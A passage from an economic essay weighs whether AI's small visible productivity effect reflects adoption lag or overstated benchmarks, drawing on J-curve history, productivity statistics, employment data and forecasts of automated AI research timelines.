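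The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, once hidden assets related to computers and software are counted. The gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to a revised draft. Official figures therefore still understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The later phase, in which they would overstate growth, had not arrived thirty years after Solow's remark, and a lag that can last this long is hard to disprove.

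They found that AI's effects were small but growing. To explain the whole slowdown in US growth, hidden investment in AI would have had to reach $107 billion in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times what companies visibly spent on AI. They considered that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much lower. These estimates predate ChatGPT and don't cover current productivity data.

### How well the comparison fits AI

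Firms often add AI to work they designed for people, much as factory owners attached electric motors to their old shafts. An insurer might give its staff a chatbot but still send every claim to the same manager. The trial in which start-ups earned more after learning how others had reorganised suggests that how work is organised matters for AI too. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) also cites a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper as confirming a J-curve among early users of industrial AI. That is closer to direct evidence, though a factory's AI systems may take far more work to install than an office assistant.

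AI differs from earlier technologies mostly in ways that suggest a shorter lag. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the delay to the time it takes for an economy to build up enough of the new technology and for firms to develop whatever else they need to use it well. The first part takes less time with AI because workers can use a model through a phone or laptop they already own. Data centres still take years to build, but customers don't have to build their own.

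Fast adoption doesn't necessarily shorten the time firms take to reorganize work. Nicholas Bloom told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that people use AI more outside work than at work, and that small firms are adopting it faster than large ones. Planning a holiday with a chatbot teaches people something about prompting, but not how their employer should reorganize its accounts department.

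Firms that adopt AI later may take less time because they can learn from earlier adopters. Britain built its national grid late, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's. David and Wright say this was because followers could adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Similarly, if software companies work out how to organise teams of AI agents, an accounting firm may need less time to do the same, provided the lessons carry over to accounting.

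AI also changes faster than motors did. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, more than thirty years after it first appeared, so a factory built around it had time to pay for itself. A firm that spends two years designing a process for people to check every step of a model's work may find that the next model makes most of the checks unnecessary. Managers who expect this have good reason to wait, and waiting would lengthen the lag. But if the next model can fit into the old process without help, the firm may never need the redesign.

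A motor couldn't redesign a factory, whereas an AI as capable as a skilled newcomer could do much of the work of integrating itself into a company. But if benchmarks overstate what current models can do in a real company, they also overstate how much the models will help reorganise it.

Messer, who runs an AI company, expects a lag of five to eight years for AI, compared with fifteen for computers, because he thinks each new technology spreads faster than the last. Bloom says major technologies usually take more than ten years to affect the whole economy. He says steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on it in their first five years, though many forecasters expect generative AI to be faster. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a small effect by late 2026 would be unsurprising on any of these timetables.

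### Technologies that never paid off

People who compare AI with electricity have picked a technology they already know succeeded. Many others disappointed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention fusion, flying cars, supersonic passenger jets, and nuclear power, which was supposed to become too cheap to meter. AI has also disappointed before. In 1967 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

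Early output figures can look the same whether a reorganisation succeeds or fails. Suppose the new procedures in the J-curve example add nothing. Measured output in the first three years is then 90, 90 and 95, compared with 90, 92 and 99 if they work. The figures are identical after one year, and after two years a good month of sales could hide the difference. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) accepts that some of the money firms spend during such a transition goes into "blind alleys", and that the eventual gains are not assured.

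Unless successful technologies start more slowly than failures, weak early results don't improve a technology's odds of eventually raising productivity. Some optimists overlook this when they treat the lack of early gains from AI as a sign that it is following electricity's path. In a hypothetical group of 20 technologies that attracted great excitement, six eventually raise productivity and 14 never do. If none of the 20 shows a gain in its first five years, a technology with no early gain has a 30% chance of success, the same as before. If three of the six successes do show early gains, only three of the remaining 17 technologies will succeed, which lowers the chance to 18%.

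Past productivity growth is a poor guide to future growth. In the United States since 1948, growth in one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so a fast decade may or may not follow a slow one. In 1999, David and Wright similarly cautioned that their historical comparison could show it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge had to come. The case that AI will raise productivity as some earlier technologies did has to rest on evidence about what AI can do, such as controlled trials and tests on paid work.

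### Early motors and computers were also worse products

The historical lags reflect more than slow adoption, because the products improved while people were adopting them. Before 1885 most electric motors produced less than one horsepower, too little for most factory machinery. In 1891 electricity was usually cheaper for workshops that needed little power, but large factories still did better with steam. Early motors also gave off sparks, which were dangerous in textile mills full of lint. Alternating-current motors later solved this problem.

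Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive, because a motor shared by several machines needs only enough power for the few working hard at any moment, while a machine with its own motor needs enough for its own peak. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install. Devine reports that most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. By 1904 most observers expected it to become the usual choice for nearly all large tools.

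A factory owner who kept the steam engine in 1884 was probably right that the electric motors on sale weren't good enough yet. By the 1920s, owners who still built new plants around drive shafts were probably missing an opportunity. If motors were good enough for most factories by about 1900, then nearly half of the 36 years between the first electric drive and the start of the productivity surge in 1919 went into improving the motors. Part of the remaining delay came from owners waiting for cheap power rather than from hesitation.

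David makes a similar point about computers. In the 1980s, general-purpose personal computers replaced machines built for a single job, such as word processing. They were more flexible but did little to improve how groups of people worked together, and owning one could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Someone writing a business letter now had to choose a format, look after the equipment and keep backup copies. Many offices used their personal computers as terminals for the old mainframe, which a much cheaper device could have done. Part of what looked like slow learning by firms was a poor fit between personal computers and office work.

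The thirty-year adoption lag for electricity includes the years engineers spent making motors worth buying. A forecaster who assumes that AI will keep improving, and then adds that lag, counts some of the same delay twice.

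## What national productivity and employment figures can show

The history of earlier technologies gives some idea of when productivity gains might appear, but interpreting today's figures also requires an estimate of how large the gains should be by now. Suppose the average employee uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and it saves 30% of that time. The saving is 0.45 hours, so the same work takes 39.55 hours. In general,

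gain in output per hour = 1 / (1 − hs) − 1

where h is the share of working time spent on tasks done with AI, and s is the share of that time it saves. Here the gain is about 1.1%. Spread over the roughly four years since ChatGPT came out, it would add a little under 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The 1.5 hours comes from a 2026 survey in which executives reported their own weekly AI use, according to Yicai, and their employees may use it more or less. The 30% saving is an assumption, somewhat below the largest savings in controlled trials. If the 1.5 hours is the time the tasks take with AI, they would have taken 2.1 hours without it, and the gain is 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that people spend all the time they save on more work.

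| Hours a week with AI | Time saved | Total gain in output per hour | Gain per year over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 14.3% | 3.4% |

The first two rows have the same gain, so even a perfect measurement of national productivity could not distinguish light use of a good model from three times as much use of a poor one.

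### Why a small effect is hard to see

US output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI contributed 0.3 percentage points, growth would have been 1.8% without it, but nobody can observe the economy without AI to check. Growth fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, an ordinary year-to-year change that was nearly three times the expected effect of AI.

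Quarterly rates vary even more. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 3.6% rate for the third quarter of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration. Differences between industries also change quickly. Manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3% that quarter, far below the wider business figure. A quarter earlier, manufacturing had grown faster than wider business, at 2.4% against 1.4%, according to Newsroom America.

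Statisticians also revise the figures as better data come in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour rose 2.8% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, then later put the increase at 2.5% (*Productivity Increased in Q4*, Used Car News). That 0.3-point revision is as large as AI's expected annual contribution. The growth rate for the second quarter of 2026 was reported as 1.4% in both August and September, but by November *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) listed it as 2.1%.

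Finding no effect in national figures doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose annual growth varies randomly around a known trend, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An average over n years has a standard error of 1/√n points. Economists would need about 44 years of data for an effect of 0.3 points a year to be twice its standard error, but only one year for an effect of two points.

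If growth had exactly matched the old trend for four years, the 95% interval for AI's effect would run from about −1 to +1 percentage points a year. That would rule out a total gain of more than about 4%, which is what five hours of use a week would produce at a 30% saving, but not the expected gain of 1.1%.

Smith (2026), in *U.S. Workers Are More Productive Than Ever*, reports that US labour productivity has been rising at its fastest pace in at least two decades, but that AI is not yet the main cause. Tight labour markets, digitisation and remote work have all contributed. Firms that struggle to hire, for example, have a strong reason to get more from their existing staff.

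The Kansas City Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that the pickup in growth since 2022 was larger than the one before the pandemic, but that fewer industries shared in it. Within professional services, the gains came mainly from computer systems design and a mixed group of other services. AI could be part of the reason, since models are strongest at programming and programmers adopted them early. But the analysis dates from February 2026, so most of the growth it covers came before coding agents could complete long tasks.

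### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise national output before anyone does useful work with it, because gross domestic product counts spending on buildings and equipment. Messer puts the largest cloud companies' spending on data centres, chips and power connections at more than $300 billion in 2025, and argues that growth would look even flatter without that spending.

Subtracting the full $300 billion would be too much, because growth depends on how much spending rises each year and GDP excludes imports. *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (Di Giovanni, 2026) describes a rise in US imports of chips, servers and computing equipment. If spending on data centres rises by $100 billion in a year and half of the increase pays for imports, the other half adds about 0.17% to GDP in a $30 trillion economy. Building data centres also adds to hours worked, so it raises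 output per hour only if the builders produce more per hour than the average worker. Construction therefore distorts total output figures more than productivity figures.

Once the data centres open, they add to the stock of capital. Economists usually split productivity growth as

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + k × growth in capital per hour

where k is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If k is 0.4 and data centres raise capital per hour by 1%, this method credits them with a 0.4% rise in output per hour, even if no other firm has changed how it works. Total factor productivity leaves that part out, so it is a better place to look for the effects of using AI.

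The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) finds no break from recent levels in total factor productivity growth, one of 12 indicators the lab tracks for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two, capital's share of income, has been rising for so long that AI can't have started the trend. The indicators are good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but they are much less informative about a gain of 1%, which would be as hard to find in total factor productivity as in output per hour.

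### What executives report

Researchers can survey firms about AI directly instead of trying to separate its effects from everything else in the national figures. The National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but Yicai reports that more than 80% of the executives said it had had no measurable effect on employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

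If the executives were a random sample, sampling error would be only about one percentage point either way. The harder problem is that they could have trouble measuring such a small gain. In a firm with 1,000 employees, a gain of 1.1% equals the output of 11 more people. If it builds up over three years while sales rise and fall by 5%, an executive would have no way to notice it.

The 80% of firms that report no effect include firms that don't use AI. Of every 100 firms, about 30 don't use it, and fewer than 20 report an effect. If all the firms reporting an effect are among the 70 that use AI, up to 28% of users have seen one. That is still a minority, but a larger share than the 80% figure suggests.

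The answers fit both explanations. Executives would report no effect whether their staff found the models useless or never tried them. A quarter of the executives didn't use AI themselves. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Yicai that the technology was already mature enough for many uses, and that leadership, staff and procedures were holding firms back. She may be right, but the survey can't confirm it without measuring how well the models did the work. The three years also include 2023, when models were much weaker.

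A smaller survey, conducted by the Atlanta Fed in March 2026, found more benefit. It covered nearly 750 executives, and more than half of their firms had invested in AI. According to the bank BMO, the executives generally reported productivity gains, mostly from greater efficiency and innovation and less from extra equipment. But they perceived larger gains than were measured. BMO suggests this is because the revenue had not yet arrived, which would be a form of lag. The executives may also have overestimated the gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

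### Profits outside the technology giants

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has looked for AI's effect on company finances. In October 2026 he compared seven technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The seven had profit margins approaching 30%, and their revenue per employee had risen steeply after inflation. The others had margins of about 10%, and neither their margins nor their revenue per employee had changed much, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies*. The summary of Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* calls this "zero financial payoff".

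Profit margins can stay the same even when AI is useful. Suppose every firm in an industry makes a product for $90 and sells it for $100. AI cuts the cost by 2%, to $88.20, and competition pushes the price down by 2%, to $98. The margin is still 10%, and the whole gain has gone to customers. Revenue per employee would reflect that gain only if statisticians adjusted for the lower price.

The seven giants are also a poor example of what firms gain from using AI, because several of them sell it, while for most of the other 493 it is a cost. Nvidia makes its profits by selling chips to companies that build data centres, and those profits would be just as high this year if the chips produced nothing of value.

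Other forces can also outweigh AI's effect on margins. Slok (2026) points out in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that health care margins have halved since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out. If a hospital group saves 1% of its costs with AI while drug prices and wages push its margin down by several points, its accounts will look like those of a group that gained nothing.

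Nordqvist (2026), in *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered*, reports an analysis of a broader group, US public companies, by Jeremy Pearce of the New York Fed. Their revenue per worker, after inflation, grew 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.7% a year from 2010 to 2019. Operating margins rose from roughly 16% to 18%.

Pearce and Slok could both be right. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*, reports Slok's July estimate that margins in big technology companies had risen from about 15% to 25% since 2023. If these companies made 15% of all sales, that rise would add 1.5 percentage points to the average margin even if no other company improved. Pearce's faster period begins three years before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most the later part of it.

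Slok has not settled on a cause. Fortune (2026) reports that in February he raised the possibility of a J-curve, then added "Maybe not". In July he named regulation, data protection and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing workflows, all of which belong to the diffusion-lag explanation. His comparison doesn't include how much each company used AI, so it can't show whether the 493 used AI heavily and gained little, or barely used it.

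### Young workers and the Danish study

Employment figures are available sooner than profit figures and can be broken down by occupation. The Stanford lab tracks 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the lab could identify. The lab divides more than 730 occupations into five groups, using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

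| Employment growth per year, November 2022 to April 2026 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | 2.0% | −3.8% |

Over the whole period, employment of young workers grew by about 7% in the least exposed occupations and fell by about 12% in the most exposed. Their employment fell substantially in both software development and customer service. The lab gives no confidence intervals for these rates.

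National employment figures can fail to show a large change in one group. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed group had 38.3% of all the workers. If young people were as common in that group as elsewhere, a 12% fall in their employment there would reduce total employment by about a third of one percent.

Some evidence suggests that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who first reported the pattern, found that it remained after they controlled for interest rates and remote work, and after they excluded technology companies. The lab also compared occupations by how people use Claude. Young people's employment did worse in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but had no clear relationship with how often users collaborate with it. Another study in the lab's review, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, found that junior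 employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

Other economists dispute this interpretation. Lambert and Schindler also found a falling share of junior hires in jobs exposed to AI, but remote work could explain it. Tucker found that hiring of young people fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but some of the decline may have begun earlier. Using data up to 2024, Johnston and Makridis found that sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment in a monthly government survey of households, though this is consistent with a fall confined to young workers.

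The lab's sample may also exaggerate the fall, because it includes only firms that stayed with ADP for the full five years. If young programmers found work at start-ups founded after 2021, the data would show less hiring at older firms but leave out the jobs at start-ups. The fall also began early, when models could do little programming without help. An immediate drop in hiring in early 2023 would more likely come from higher interest rates, or from managers' expectations of AI, than from what the models could do.

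*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. But employment changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged employees to use AI. If AI had replaced young workers, their employment should have fallen more at firms that encouraged its use. This is evidence against AI as the cause of the Danish pattern, and it conflicts with what Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in the United States.

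Comparing employment at firms that encourage AI use with employment at firms that don't provides weak evidence about what the models can do. Employees often use AI without encouragement, so the two groups of firms may differ little in how much they use it. If staff used AI for three hours a week at firms that encourage it and two hours at the rest, and AI saved 30% of that time, output per hour would differ by only about 0.8%. A firm could easily gain that much without changing how many people it employs.

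Firms can also use AI without cutting jobs. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports this from New York Fed surveys of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. If AI makes a service cheaper, the lower price may attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed, so stable employment alone doesn't show whether AI is useful.

### Gains that output statistics miss

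Some benefits of AI, however large, would not appear in national figures. To calculate real output, statisticians divide what customers spend by an index of prices. If a law firm uses AI to find twice as many problems in a contract but still charges $1,000 for the review, real output rises only if the price index accounts for the better quality. Statisticians find that adjustment hard to make for services. The figures can also miss a drop in quality, such as when a firm replaces good customer support with a worse chatbot and charges the same price.

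Measured output also leaves out the benefits of free services, whether or not a chatbot replaces a paid consultation. Messer argues that millions of people who had no access to a human doctor, lawyer or tutor can now get help from an AI one. Those people weren't paying for a consultation before, so their benefit doesn't change measured output.

These benefits are small compared with the economy, though they may be large compared with AI's expected effect on output. If 100 million Americans each valued chatbots at $50 a month more than they paid for them, the uncounted value would be $60 billion a year, or 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy. It would have to be many times larger to hide a transformation of ordinary work.

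The main US productivity figure also excludes government and non-profit organisations, so the 2.1% leaves out time that AI saves a teacher in a state school or a nurse in a non-profit hospital. It also leaves out most of the unrecorded investment behind the J-curve.

If national figures miss large gains from AI, that would count against the view that benchmarks overstate what models can do, since people would be getting more from the models than the figures show. But it would be weak evidence that a model can do a whole job, because a useful answer to a medical question doesn't show that the model could run a clinic for a day.

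### How strong a null result would have to be

A finding of no effect rules out a wider range of time savings when people use AI more. Suppose a careful study finds no average change in output per hour, with a 95% interval from −2% to +2%. The formula for the gain then gives the largest time saving compatible with that result.

| Hours a week with AI | Largest time saving the result allows |
|---|---|
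| 1.5 | 52% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 4% |

For people who use AI for 1.5 hours a week, the study would be consistent with a model that halves the time their tasks take. For people who use it for ten hours a week, the study would rule out any saving above 8%, which would be hard to reconcile with high benchmark scores unless checking the AI's work took up most of the time saved.

National figures rule out the claim that AI already does a fifth of all work without human help. If it did, output per hour would be about 25% higher, and there has been no rise close to that size. People who believe in diffusion lag make a different claim, that models could do much more than firms ask of them. Output figures can't test this, because firms that ask little of the models would gain little output even if the models could do much more.

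National figures would be more informative if employees used AI more. Suppose that by 2031 the average employee used AI for ten hours a week. A 30% time saving in those hours would raise output per hour by 8%, or about 1.6 points a year if it came over five years. With the same yearly variation of one point, the five-year average would have a standard error of 0.45 points. Growth that stayed on its old trend would then be about three and a half standard errors below the prediction.

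Even that would not prove that benchmarks had overstated the models' ability. If human approvals or other bottlenecks limited output, saving a lot of time on individual tasks might increase it only a little. Firms might also be using the saved time to reorganise, which the figures would mostly miss.

A null result would count most against AI's real ability if it came from firms that had removed these obstacles. These firms would have staff who used AI for at least ten hours a week, and would have redesigned approvals and other procedures around it. The null result would be that, after about seven years, they still produced no more per hour than similar firms that used little AI. Seven years is roughly how long the gains from firms' IT spending took to peak. Even a firm that reorganised around ChatGPT on the day of its release would not reach that point until late 2029.

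## What each explanation implies for AI timelines and risk forecasts

Several forecasters expect AI to take over AI research well before late 2029. Overstated benchmarks or slow adoption could make such dates too early, depending on what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the date when AI can do something from the dates when people deploy it and when it changes society. In a 2023 survey it cites, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference.

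If benchmarks overstate what AI can do, every date forecast by extending a benchmark trend is too early, because nobody can deploy an ability that doesn't exist yet. If the cause is slow adoption, effects on the whole economy will come later, but uses that need few adopters will hardly be delayed.

### How far overstatement moves a date

The best models' 27-hour horizon needs six more doublings to reach 1,728 hours, or about a working year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in September 2028. If horizons on real work are always four times shorter, they need two extra doublings, which take about seven months. In general,

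delay = d × log₂ r

where d is the doubling time and r is how many times shorter the real-work horizon is. The delay is the same whether the target is a week's work or a year's. If r is growing, however, real-work horizons double more slowly than benchmark ones, and distant targets slip much further.

| Horizon on real work | Its doubling time | Reaches a working year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on benchmarks | 3.6 months | September 2028 | None |
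| Always 4 times shorter | 3.6 months | April 2029 | 7 months |
| 4 times shorter now, ratio doubles every year | 5.1 months | April 2030 | 20 months |
| 4 times shorter now, ratio doubles every 7.2 months | 7.2 months | September 2031 | 36 months |

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this ratio isn't growing rapidly. That would delay a forecast by only four to six months. OpenAI's records of delegated tasks suggest a ratio of about twelve, which would mean a 13-month delay if it stayed constant. But they also suggest that the horizon on delegated tasks doubles about every five months, as would happen if the ratio doubled roughly once a year. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated during that period, so this is weak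 evidence that the ratio is growing.

Forecast dates also depend on the choice of benchmark. Redwood estimates that AI time horizons on software tasks that take little money or effort to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though it had expected them to be only four times as long. A forecaster who used such tasks would predict dates about 16 months earlier than one who used METR's.

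### Uses that need few adopters

A handful of companies could automate AI research without any bank or hospital changing how it works. These companies face little friction in adopting AI, so slow adoption is a poor reason to expect automated research to come later. Consumer products might also give little warning of automated research. In their 2025 debate, Cotra told Narayanan she worried that AI companies would direct AI mainly at AI and hardware research, and put off products such as a great personal assistant until better AI made them easier to build.

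Cyberattacks also need few adopters, and attackers can tolerate failure. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any given company. No employer would keep a worker who failed 95% of the time, but an attacker who tried 100 companies would have a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. Slow adoption can increase the danger, because companies that are slow to use AI for defence stay exposed for longer. Overstated ability matters more for attacks that need laboratory work, because each failure uses up time and materials.

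Slow adoption can also leave a lot of AI ability unused until an obstacle is removed, and firms then adopt it quickly. Suppose the law bars insurers from using AI to settle claims until 2030, while the share of that work models can do rises steadily from 20% in 2026 to 80% in 2030. Insurers' output in 2029 would show no effect from AI, but in 2030 they could hand over 80% of the work. The jump would be smaller if they also had to redesign their systems, or if benchmarks had overstated what the models could do.

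### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a 33-parameter model to forecast automated research. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the original version, the forecasters chose the time horizon they thought such an AI would need. The model then estimated the "effective compute" required (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and when a company would have it. Later stages simulate how AI gains research taste, or judgment about which experiments to run, and how this speeds up progress.

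Forecasters can allow for benchmark overstatement by requiring a longer time horizon before they count an AI as an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo had required three years at 80% reliability, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut this to one year in April because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. Time horizons had also kept growing quickly with newer models. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

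Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether each doubling of that horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the parameter for the second question could move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has only eight parameters.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. A simple version of the second method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

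months to go = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time of u − 1. Kokotajlo's estimates of 2, 20 and five months give a date of about May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value given METR's trial results, the date would slip to spring 2030. Overestimating how much AI helps programmers could therefore make this forecast two years too early.

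All three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people estimated the parameters for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The revenue-based method also doesn't isolate ability, because revenue depends on adoption too.

The group's forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's members also now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar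 work before 2028.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group takes to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Among the simulations that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But those simulations come from a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong, and the group hasn't worked out why. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

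Benchmark overstatement could still affect these dates, because METR's main published evidence for the doubling is an index of benchmark scores.

### Whether automated research would lead to general ability

Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best human experts at nearly everything. The forecast depends on the acceleration compounding, and a single doubling of progress doesn't show that it will.

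Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages: better AI does more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. He thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. But the shortage could still limit progress later, so he thinks the evidence supports early automation of AI research more strongly than runaway progress afterwards.

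Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other kinds of work to do them well, and collecting that data could be slow. Someone who already expected slow data collection to stall progress has no reason to change their mind because of METR's assessment.

Patel thinks benchmarks overstate how useful models are for most jobs, but he still expects superintelligence soon because he sees AI research as an exception. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which models have recently excelled, because researchers can test whether a new method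 makes training more efficient without needing a new theory. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models are worse than people at almost everything and can't edit his videos.

One critic replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a model can improve a score without becoming more capable. Patel points to a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Machine-learning researchers made most of the data improvements by filtering text and generating artificial examples, without expertise in other fields. But the study doesn't fully answer Tadepalli's objection, because filtering text is very different from learning what a video audience likes.

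### The case for slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, partly because developers need feedback from real use. AlphaZero, a chess program, surpassed every human after three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars have needed two decades of work and careful road trials, according to Second Thoughts. AI research is closer to chess because many experiments run entirely on computers, but a medical AI may still need years of feedback from hospitals.

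"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether AI can greatly outperform people at some important tasks. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections, for example, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. It also predicts that people will keep supervising AI, because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be profitable.

Cowen is optimistic about the technology itself. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, written in February 2025, he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still have to approve them. Sectors that improve slowly also tend to become a larger share of the economy, which holds back average growth. Raising growth from 2% to 2.5% would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, and 16% larger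 after thirty, than it would otherwise have been.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are also very optimistic about AI's abilities. They suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. At 4.5%, the economy would double in about 16 years, compared with 28 years at Cowen's 2.5%.

All of these growth forecasts are compatible with automated AI research in 2027. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. About 80% of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. That is also compatible with automated AI research in 2027, since dangerous AI could arrive while offices and growth rates still look ordinary.

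### Preparation and policy

The forecasters' views suggest different preparations, and each relies on evidence that would be misleading if the forecast were wrong.

| Forecaster | Expects | Preparation this suggests | Evidence to give up if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Pause or slow frontier development | METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic |
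| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds | Monitor research inside AI companies | Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Act before AI can do most jobs | Mathematics as a preview of AI research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades of gradual change | Human oversight and failsafes in each field | Self-driving cars as a guide to AI |
| Cowen | Half a point of extra growth a year | Remove bottlenecks such as slow drug approval | Steady past growth as a guide to the future |

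Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If they are wrong about when one will be built, a pause would delay useful products for little gain in safety. But oversight that develops one field at a time could come too late if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

Governments can use different timelines for different policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, while help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs. It suggests that governments reconsider longer timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Waiting for effects on jobs is riskier if AI has a lot of unused ability, as in the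 insurance example, so governments should plan help for workers before job losses appear.

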